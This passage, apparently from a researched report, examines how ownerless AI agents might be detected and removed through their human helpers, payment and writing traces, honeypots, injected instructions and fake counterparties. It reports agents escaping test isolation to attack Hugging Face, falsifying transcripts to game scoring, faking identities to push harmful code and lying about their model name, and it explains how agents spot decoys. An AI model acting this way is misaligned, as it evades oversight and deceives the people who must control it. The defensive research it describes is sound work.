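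By 31 May the labels varied more. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, all but one from RentAHuman. The labels attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots, and 31 were unclear. The 72 came from only 20 names, and nobody had verified the labels. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the tasks.

A fair guess is that agents posted between a tenth and a third of the listings, and that people closely supervised some of those agents. Becher cites a Wired reporter who found company founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their start-ups. Humans also used the task board to look for work, and Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reports that they overran it within a week. Neither study identified any poster as an agent without an owner.

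### The Hugging Face incident: no helpers, but a company's computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face without human help, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They divided up the work, and for a time one agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments.

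The incident is good evidence that agents can organise a difficult digital operation without people, but weaker evidence that they can survive without people, because OpenAI was paying for their computers and electricity. According to Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay about agents without owners, the agents never copied themselves to machines elsewhere or tried to obtain their own computing power, so someone could ultimately have shut them down. Their activity fell sharply after many of the test runs ended.

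Later that month, an agent that did need people's cooperation was less successful. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the agent tried to get the volunteers who maintained a software project to accept harmful code. It used invented identities to make the code look trustworthy. The attempt failed after an outsider became suspicious and warned everyone publicly. The warning about the code was enough to protect the project, but it would not have told police where the agent was running.

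### Does needing people make an agent easier to remove?

Hu and Rong describe the developers' switch and the rules of X as "stacked veto points", where people can override an agent no matter how well its processor protects it. They are writing about companies and developers, but hired workers could create similar weaknesses.

Police can identify the workers an agent hires and use them as witnesses. In nearly a third of the tasks YeckehZaare examined, workers were asked to prove their identity, and workers also give their location when they register.

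Workers can also report the agent or cheat it. Spore.fun's agents lost money to snipers, and one agent, which stored every message it received, began repeating an insult that internet trolls kept sending it. A courier holding an agent's goods could more simply steal them. Hydra's shops discouraged theft by having couriers beaten. An agent that copied them would need to hire enforcers, who could also report it.

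Finally, police can take a worker's place. Anyone can register on RentAHuman, but an officer might wait a long time for a job because the typical listing in February had 29 applicants. With the site's help, police could instead take over the account of someone the agent had already hired.

The opposing view is that agents will need too few people for human intermediaries to be a significant weak point. Qu and colleagues argue that everything an agent needs to support itself through online work already exists. Hyperdimensional goes further and calls agents without owners inevitable. It predicts that groups of them will spread across dozens of cloud companies, which would make them very hard to dismantle.

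Even an agent that hires people may reveal little to them. Hu and Fangting draw on Krook's analysis of an AI "criminal mastermind", which plans a crime and pays strangers to carry out harmless-looking parts of it. None of them knows the whole plan. Police who questioned them would find no employer to arrest, and nothing like the forum posts Ross Ulbricht wrote before Silk Road was famous.

Hu co-wrote work on both sides of this argument. The two positions are compatible, because one is about real agents in 2025 and the other is about what later agents might do. Hu and Rong (2026) connect them in *Sovereign Agents* by arguing that an agent's independence comes from the infrastructure it runs on. If so, removing an agent is only as hard as interrupting that infrastructure.

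The evidence supports the claim that digital work needs few people, at least for a single operation like the one against Hugging Face. It is less convincing on whether agents can earn a living. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a cheap model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would have about $32 left for everything else. They also mention a test in which agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

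The claim that hired strangers know little is better supported. Workers on RentAHuman could not tell whether a person or a program was employing them, let alone why. But the website has records of the employer's account, payments and messages. Hydra kept such records from the police for years. RentAHuman is a three-person company in San Francisco, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, and would presumably have to obey an American court order.

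RentAHuman also has little competition. YeckehZaare found one task on a rival site and none on another, and when he checked again in August, the two sites had four tasks in total. An agent banned from RentAHuman could still try an ordinary freelance site, where it might have to pass as a person.

So needing people probably does make an agent easier to remove, mostly because of the companies that connect it to those people. The worker who photographs a building for $10 is a poor lead, much less useful than the company that processed the payment.

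### How the risk grows with each contact

A simple calculation helps to show what an agent gains by dealing with fewer people. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that each contact has the same chance $p$ of exposing the operation, for example because a worker becomes suspicious and calls the police. If the contacts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ contacts exposes it is:

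$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each contact carries a 1 per cent chance of exposure ($p = 0.01$), the chance of at least one exposure is about 10 per cent with 10 contacts and 63 per cent with 100.

But a worker who calls the police may have nothing to give them except an abandoned chat account. If only 5 per cent of exposures lead back to the agent's machines or money, the chance that any one contact does so is $0.01 \times 0.05$, or 0.05 per cent.

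| Contacts | At least one exposure | At least one exposure that leads back to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 39% |

On these assumptions, an agent's risk of discovery would reach 63 per cent only after about 2,000 contacts. An agent whose helpers know almost nothing therefore has little reason to avoid hiring them, unless it needs a great many. The number of contacts could still grow quickly if the agent copied itself, since 100 copies with 10 contacts each would have 1,000 in total.

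Real contacts' risks of exposure are unlikely to be independent. If an agent hires 100 people through one account, the website may detect all of them or none. In the extreme case, where all contacts are exposed together or not at all, the chance of any exposure stays at 1 per cent however many people the agent hires, but an exposure gives police every name at once.

The chance of exposure also changes over time. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive tasks, which caught 52 of the February listings with only one false alarm. If a website adopted such rules after a scandal, every similar task would immediately become riskier. An agent could then lower the risk again by changing its accounts and wording.

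Weak leads can also add up, as they did in the search for Silk Road's operator. Ten workers who each knew one delivery address might together reveal a pattern that none of them could see alone. The 5 per cent figure would then be too low for an agent with many helpers.

### What an agent loses by avoiding people

An agent that does without humans loses income above all. Spore.fun's agents got their money from human speculators, and most other honest work ultimately has a human customer. Hyperdimensional predicts that competition among agents will push the price of online piecework down until it barely covers their running costs, and that many will turn to crime because it pays better. Theft and extortion need no helpers, but they create victims, who have a stronger reason than any hired worker to call the police. An agent could steal small amounts to attract less attention, as the operator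 of the Sality botnet seems to have done.

An agent that hires nobody also can't do much in the physical world. It couldn't deliver drugs, for example. Three-quarters of the tasks labelled as coming from agents required physical action, compared with 45 per cent of those labelled as coming from humans. The difference may not be typical of agents, because 30 of the 72 tasks were research fieldwork. Hyperdimensional describes agents without owners as inevitable but proposes making it deliberately difficult for them to act in the physical world, for instance by allowing only agents with a responsible human to operate construction equipment.

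Accounts are usually easier to do without. Eight of the February listings asked workers to open accounts in bulk, at a median price of $13 each, which suggests whoever posted them could not easily open the accounts alone. An agent without such help would have to rely on services that take cryptocurrency and don't check customers' identities, and police can approach those companies too.

Finally, an agent without human helpers loses the people who could repair it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent working alone for a long time can build on its own small errors, and that changing its own methods can break things that used to work. Spore.fun's developers could notice a problem that the agents missed. Current agents are better programmers than those were, and several copies could check each other's work, though copies of the same model may share the same blind spot. A broken server still needs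 a technician, but the technician works for the hosting company and doesn't need to know that the agent exists.

An agent that accepted all these losses would probably stay small and poor. It could still be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no income, no couriers and no accounts of their own.

### Traces that could replace human mistakes

Old email addresses helped identify Ulbricht and Alexandre Cazes. An AI agent has no such address, but it starts leaving traces as soon as it runs.

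Investigators may learn more from an agent's logs than from a human suspect. METR's investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of which recorded the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The agents had tried to falsify the transcripts to fool the test, and about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. But METR had the transcripts only because OpenAI provided them. If nobody owned the agent, police would have to collect server records from each hosting company, and they might see the agent's reasoning only if they seized a machine before the agent erased its files. If the machine had a sealed processor, they might not be able to read the reasoning even then.

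Payments are harder to hide, because an agent has to keep buying computing power. The snipers on Spore.fun could tell when an agent was about to launch a token by watching the public wallets that paid for new tokens. Hu and Rong used the same public ledger to follow agents from creation to deletion. Investigators could do this too, and look for wallets that pay for servers at regular intervals. Using Monero or a mixing service would make the payments harder to trace, as it does with human suspects.

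Agents also leave traces in their writing. The original Spore.fun agent published 17,214 posts in four months, far more than Ulbricht left for investigators to compare. An agent could change its style for every conversation more easily than a person can, but it may not do so without a reason. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles, some of them from accounts apparently run by software. The account that posted every 28 seconds used three names, one of them "Claude", but kept the same account number. If copies of an agent share such habits, recognising one could help police find the others, and the style may also reveal which model is writing.

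Agents also make simple mistakes. One automated system on RentAHuman hired people to make phone calls and told some of them to send the results to an internet address that always refers to the computer using it. The address would have worked for a program on the system's own machine, but workers who used it would have reached only their own computers.

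## Decoys and fake counterparties against AI agents

Investigators can set traps for AI agents instead of waiting for them to make mistakes. Police have long trapped people by ordering drugs from them, running Hansa in its administrators' names or advertising fake DDoS services. These stings worked because people trusted somebody they had never met. Defenders are now trying to trap AI agents in similar ways, mostly with honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) trace the idea back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into a Californian laboratory.

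### Bots, agents and people

The right decoy depends on the attacker. In *SoK*, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) distinguish scripted bots, AI agents and humans. A scripted bot repeats the same steps whatever it finds, so a simple decoy that accepts a password and records the next few commands is enough. A skilled person notices small inconsistencies, so fooling one may require a complete working system. An AI agent adapts to what it finds, but a decoy run by a language model can often improvise replies convincing enough to keep the agent going. Bridges and colleagues therefore think such decoys are best suited to catching agents.

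Agents also differ from both bots and people in how they handle text. A bot ignores instructions written in English, and a person would find it odd to receive them from a server. An agent reads everything the server sends and may act on it within seconds, so a defender can try to direct it by including instructions in the server's responses.

### Giving the agent orders

A prompt injection is text that an AI system receives as ordinary material but follows as an instruction. Criminals use prompt injections to hijack other people's agents. In defensive prompt injection, a decoy contains text meant to make an attacking agent reveal or defeat itself.

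Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up decoy servers for AI agents in 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes servers at ten internet addresses, some with names that suggested government work. The login message, the replies to common commands and some of the files contained instructions for any language model to run a strange command before doing anything else. An attacker that obeyed then received a request to reveal its original instructions. The researchers also timed the attackers' replies, because their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds and a person needs longer to read and type.

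In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. At least one of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and may have been a person playing along. By December 2025 the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both the text and the timing test. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the number of attempts passed 21 million in early 2026, but the number of possible agents was still 14.

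These counts are weak evidence of how many agents attack computers today. The decoys looked like ordinary servers and mostly attracted bulk scanning. They could detect only agents that obeyed the injected text, which Palisade had tested on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, so the count could stay the same even if the number of agents grew.

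*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) suggests how much has changed. The researchers used a well-known injection to ask five recent models to send their names to a web address. In 30 runs, none gave its own name. The agents sent a blank, a placeholder or a false name supplied by the injection 27 times. In all 21 runs that the researchers could check for suspicion, the agent recognised the text as a prompt injection while it was still attacking, and in 12 of them it went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap because of the injection. One agent advised its operator to warn others about the address.

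An injection can still show that a language model is present, since an ordinary bot would have sent nothing. But it now tends to reveal the decoy too.

### Making the agent fill in a form

Pasquini and colleagues propose a less obvious decoy, the shibboleth trap, which offers something the agent is looking for but requires information first. Real systems often do the same, so the request looks routine. The trap is named after a biblical password that exposed strangers by their pronunciation.

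One decoy posed as a server with access keys for a group of substations. It worked in three steps:

1. To open a session, the agent had to state which AI model it was using. The decoy rejected placeholders and the names of retired models.
2. To request the keys, the agent had to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
3. When the decoy had accepted the last text, it released the fake keys.

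Most agents eventually gave their real model's name, although many tried a false one first. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave the names of six older models before its own. The researchers therefore used the first properly formed name that was not on a list of common false ones. Across three decoys that asked for a name, this rule gave the correct name in 89 per cent of runs. In the comparison with prompt injection, the form obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs.

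If an agent gives no usable name, its writing may still identify the model. The researchers count short sequences of characters in the agent's texts, give more weight to the unusual ones and average the results into a list of numbers, $f$. They compare this with a stored average $T_m$ for each known model $m$:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \cos(f - \mu,\ T_m - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all stored samples. Subtracting it removes what the models have in common, and the formula picks the model whose remaining traits are most similar.

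The researchers told 15 models apart with 90 to 92 per cent accuracy, using the name an agent gave where possible and its writing otherwise. This held when they tested the method on tasks and agent frameworks left out of the writing samples. But most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their names. The method identified the right model from writing alone in 45 per cent of runs on one decoy and 54 per cent on another. That is far better than the roughly 7 per cent expected from guessing, but too unreliable to build a case on.

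An operator can easily tell an agent to lie. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, the agents obeyed in 92 per cent of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95 to 8 per cent. Identification from writing alone was still 77 per cent accurate, in a test limited to one task. The researchers suggest ignoring a stated name unless a writing sample is available for that model. This raised the combined method's accuracy to 79 per cent, but all the false names in the test belonged to models without a sample. An operator would probably defeat this fix by choosing the name of a model that has one.

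Another decoy identifies an agent's framework without asking the agent any questions. The framework is the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The decoy leaks three passwords in different formats. Some frameworks hide certain formats from the model, so the password the agent tries, and whether part of it is missing, help to reveal the framework. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for two and a half minutes to see when the framework times out, and checks whether it sends several requests at once or one after another. These clues identified which of four frameworks was in use in 92 per cent of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with the model Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the framework's effects from the model's.

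The researchers have also put a few decoys on the internet, and these have recorded real attacks. One attack came from DeepSeek-V4.1 running in a framework called DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the study. The decoy could presumably identify both because the agent named them.

### Why a model's name is not an address

Knowing that an attacker uses DeepSeek-V4.1 does little to identify it, because thousands of agents may be running the same model in the same framework. The decoy also records the internet address the requests come from, but this may belong to a Tor relay or a hijacked computer.

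The model's name is most useful when only one company runs the model. Police could ask that company which customer's agent wrote the log entry and risk assessment, and the customer's account might lead to a payment card or a wallet. But if the developer has published the model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and there may be no company to ask.

Fingerprints could still help investigators connect attacks on different victims, but they would not show whether an agent had an owner. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that distinguishing an agent under human control from one outside it is an unsolved problem, so police could catch an ownerless agent in a decoy without realising it had no owner.

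### Wasting an attacker's time

A decoy can be useful even if it identifies nobody. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, May 2026), a test framework, measures how long decoys can keep attackers busy. In its tests, language models imitated 16 web applications by making up every reply, so there was no real system to break into. The researchers gave hacking agents a goal, such as deleting a database table, and told them to leave if they thought they had found a honeypot.

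The agents sent the improvised decoys 78.5 requests on average, compared with 30.7 for decoys with fixed replies. They recognised the improvised decoys in 24 per cent of runs and the fixed ones far more often. When the researchers told the decoys to try prompt injection, agents recognised them 50 per cent of the time and the average attack fell to 49 requests. Telling the decoys to persuade attackers that the application was secure lengthened attacks to 102 requests, but agents recognised 45 per cent of those decoys. Slow replies also gave decoys away, since even the fastest models in the main test took more than three seconds to respond.

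On average, an attacking agent cost 3.5 times as much to run as the decoy. A criminal with savings could absorb that, but an agent that pays for its own servers has to earn the money back. Bridges and colleagues call the deliberate use of this weakness a "denial-of-wallet" attack. In *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, describes testing nine kinds of misleading documents and time-wasting puzzles on seven models. Townsend's *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (2026) reports that the traps cut the success of attacks by up to 91 per cent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The 91 per cent figure is the best result from a company testing its own idea, so a typical defender should expect a smaller reduction.

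*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that uses decoys and redirects attackers. Before any attack, a language model reads an application's source code, predicts where an intruder will strike, and plans fake pages and passwords. When a visitor uses one of these or attacks a predicted weak point, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

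The researchers tested this in November 2026 against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a hacking framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July. The table gives the number of tasks in which the attacker compromised the real application.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | With planned decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
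| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX's attacks still worked in 26 of its 60 tasks against these decoys, but only on the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in less than half a minute. Although the researchers had warned ARTEX to distrust convenient shortcuts, it reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks across two versions of the defence. In five of those reports, it also correctly called something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same warning and never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so agents seem to differ a good deal in how easily they are fooled.

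The experiment was easier for the defender than real life, because the router always knew which requests came from the attacker. An agent that switched to a new internet address would look like a new visitor. Roh and colleagues did not compare their method with blocking the same visitors.

Two security companies, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, also found that AI models often fall for decoys (Chee, 2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). But some agents can recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite one that correctly identified common honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when given a list of clues, compared with 19 per cent without it.

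Knowledge of how to detect decoys may spread faster among AI agents than among people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that once a popular framework includes a test for decoys, everyone who uses the framework has it. Defenders can automate their work too. Pasquini and colleagues used AI agents to design their traps, then asked the attacking agents what had made them suspicious.

### False trading partners

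A honeypot is a fake victim, but in many stings police offer suspects a business relationship instead. The FBI created NexFundAI, a cryptocurrency token and company, to catch market manipulators. Firms called market makers were faking trades to make tokens look popular. In an announcement published by the IRS, Jodi Cohen, who led the FBI's Boston office, called creating the token an "unprecedented step".

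A judge unsealed charges against 18 people and companies on 9 October 2024 (Schwartz, 2024, *The FBI created its own crypto token called ‘NexFundAI’*). One of the companies, CLS Global, pleaded guilty. It had to pay $428,059 and stay out of American cryptocurrency markets for three years (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency “Wash Trading”*).

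NexFundAI caught people and their companies, not AI agents, but it is a useful precedent because an agent can trade a token or deal with a company online as easily as a person can. Police could also offer an agent several other kinds of false partner.

A fake buyer could buy the agent's work with cryptocurrency as a test, then trace the payment to see which servers the agent rents. A fake employer could ask for enough writing to identify the model, and an agent that fills in forms for clients every day would have little reason to find the request strange. Officers could also pose as people for the agent to hire.

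A fake host would probably reveal the most, because the agent would move onto a computer that the police controlled. They could copy its files and watch it contact other copies of itself, unless it kept its secrets in a sealed processor. The hacker JiLsi exposed his forum in this way when he moved it to an FBI agent's server. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest decoys that offer what a self-sustaining agent would need, such as computing power, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They think these decoys could provide one of the few early warnings that such agents exist.

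The evidence for false partners is much thinner than the evidence for honeypots. Vero, Roh, Pasquini and their colleagues all tested agents that had orders to attack a computer, usually for an hour or less. None tested whether an agent looking for a server would choose a false host over a real one, how long it would stay, or whether it would lead investigators to its other copies. There is no known case of police catching an ownerless agent this way. An agent might check a new partner more thoroughly than a person would, but copies of the same agent might all make the same checks, so a false host that fooled one copy could fool many others.

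### Striking back

Setting up a decoy is generally uncontroversial, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA encourages businesses to do it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*). Legal difficulties begin when a defender's code runs on somebody else's computer.

The security company NebuSec built seven decoys to trap the AI agent ARTEX. In 36 laboratory runs of six of the decoys, 33 ended with NebuSec's code running inside the agent's container, a partly isolated area of the attacker's machine. The seventh decoy succeeded in all eight of its runs (David, 2026, *ARTEX Honeypots*). The successful traps did not use prompt injection, so training a model to ignore injected instructions would not necessarily protect it. Code running inside the container might be able to report where the agent was running or shut it down, which a shibboleth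 trap can't do.

Pasquini and colleagues regard such methods as a form of "hack-back" and therefore not generally usable. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and has no general exception for victims who strike back, though it does exempt lawfully authorised police investigations. A company that used NebuSec's trap on a real attacker could be breaking the law. Police could ask a judge for a warrant, as the FBI did before taking over Kelihos.

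An agent's lack of an owner would not remove this restriction, because the computer it runs on still belongs to someone, perhaps a cloud company or another victim whose laptop was hijacked. The law is less clear about text that persuades an agent to delete itself, because the defender has only put words on its own server but intends them to cause damage elsewhere.

### Harmless agents and entrapment

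Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect honeypots to raise almost no false alarms, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. That is plausible inside a company's private network, but on the open internet a decoy may also attract search engines, researchers and agents doing errands for their owners.

A trap for attackers can also harm ordinary visitors. When Vero and colleagues told their decoys to use prompt injection only on suspected AI attackers, some decoys also used it on ordinary test requests, and the share of tests they passed fell from 84 to 62 per cent. In Roh and colleagues' system, a customer whom the router mistook for an attacker would stay on the copy indefinitely, perhaps placing orders that nobody received. The router never made this mistake in 117 runs with a harmless program, but that program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything.

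Attackers can also use decoys to harm others. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies to honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those companies.

Entrapment is a defence for people accused of a crime, so nobody could raise it on behalf of an ownerless agent. It could matter if police charged the person who released the agent, or a courier who worked for it. An American court would then have to decide whether the police had induced the defendant when they had made their offer only to the software, perhaps years after anyone last controlled it. English judges can stop a prosecution if the police effectively created the crime, but this also requires a defendant.

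Stings against AI agents raise the same concern as entrapment, even where the legal rule doesn't apply. A sting should catch those who would have offended anyway, but an agent that uses a password left in plain view might never have broken into anything. If police shut it down on that evidence alone, they could destroy a harmless agent and cut off the people who relied on it. They would have a better case if they had also recorded what the agent did before it found the bait.
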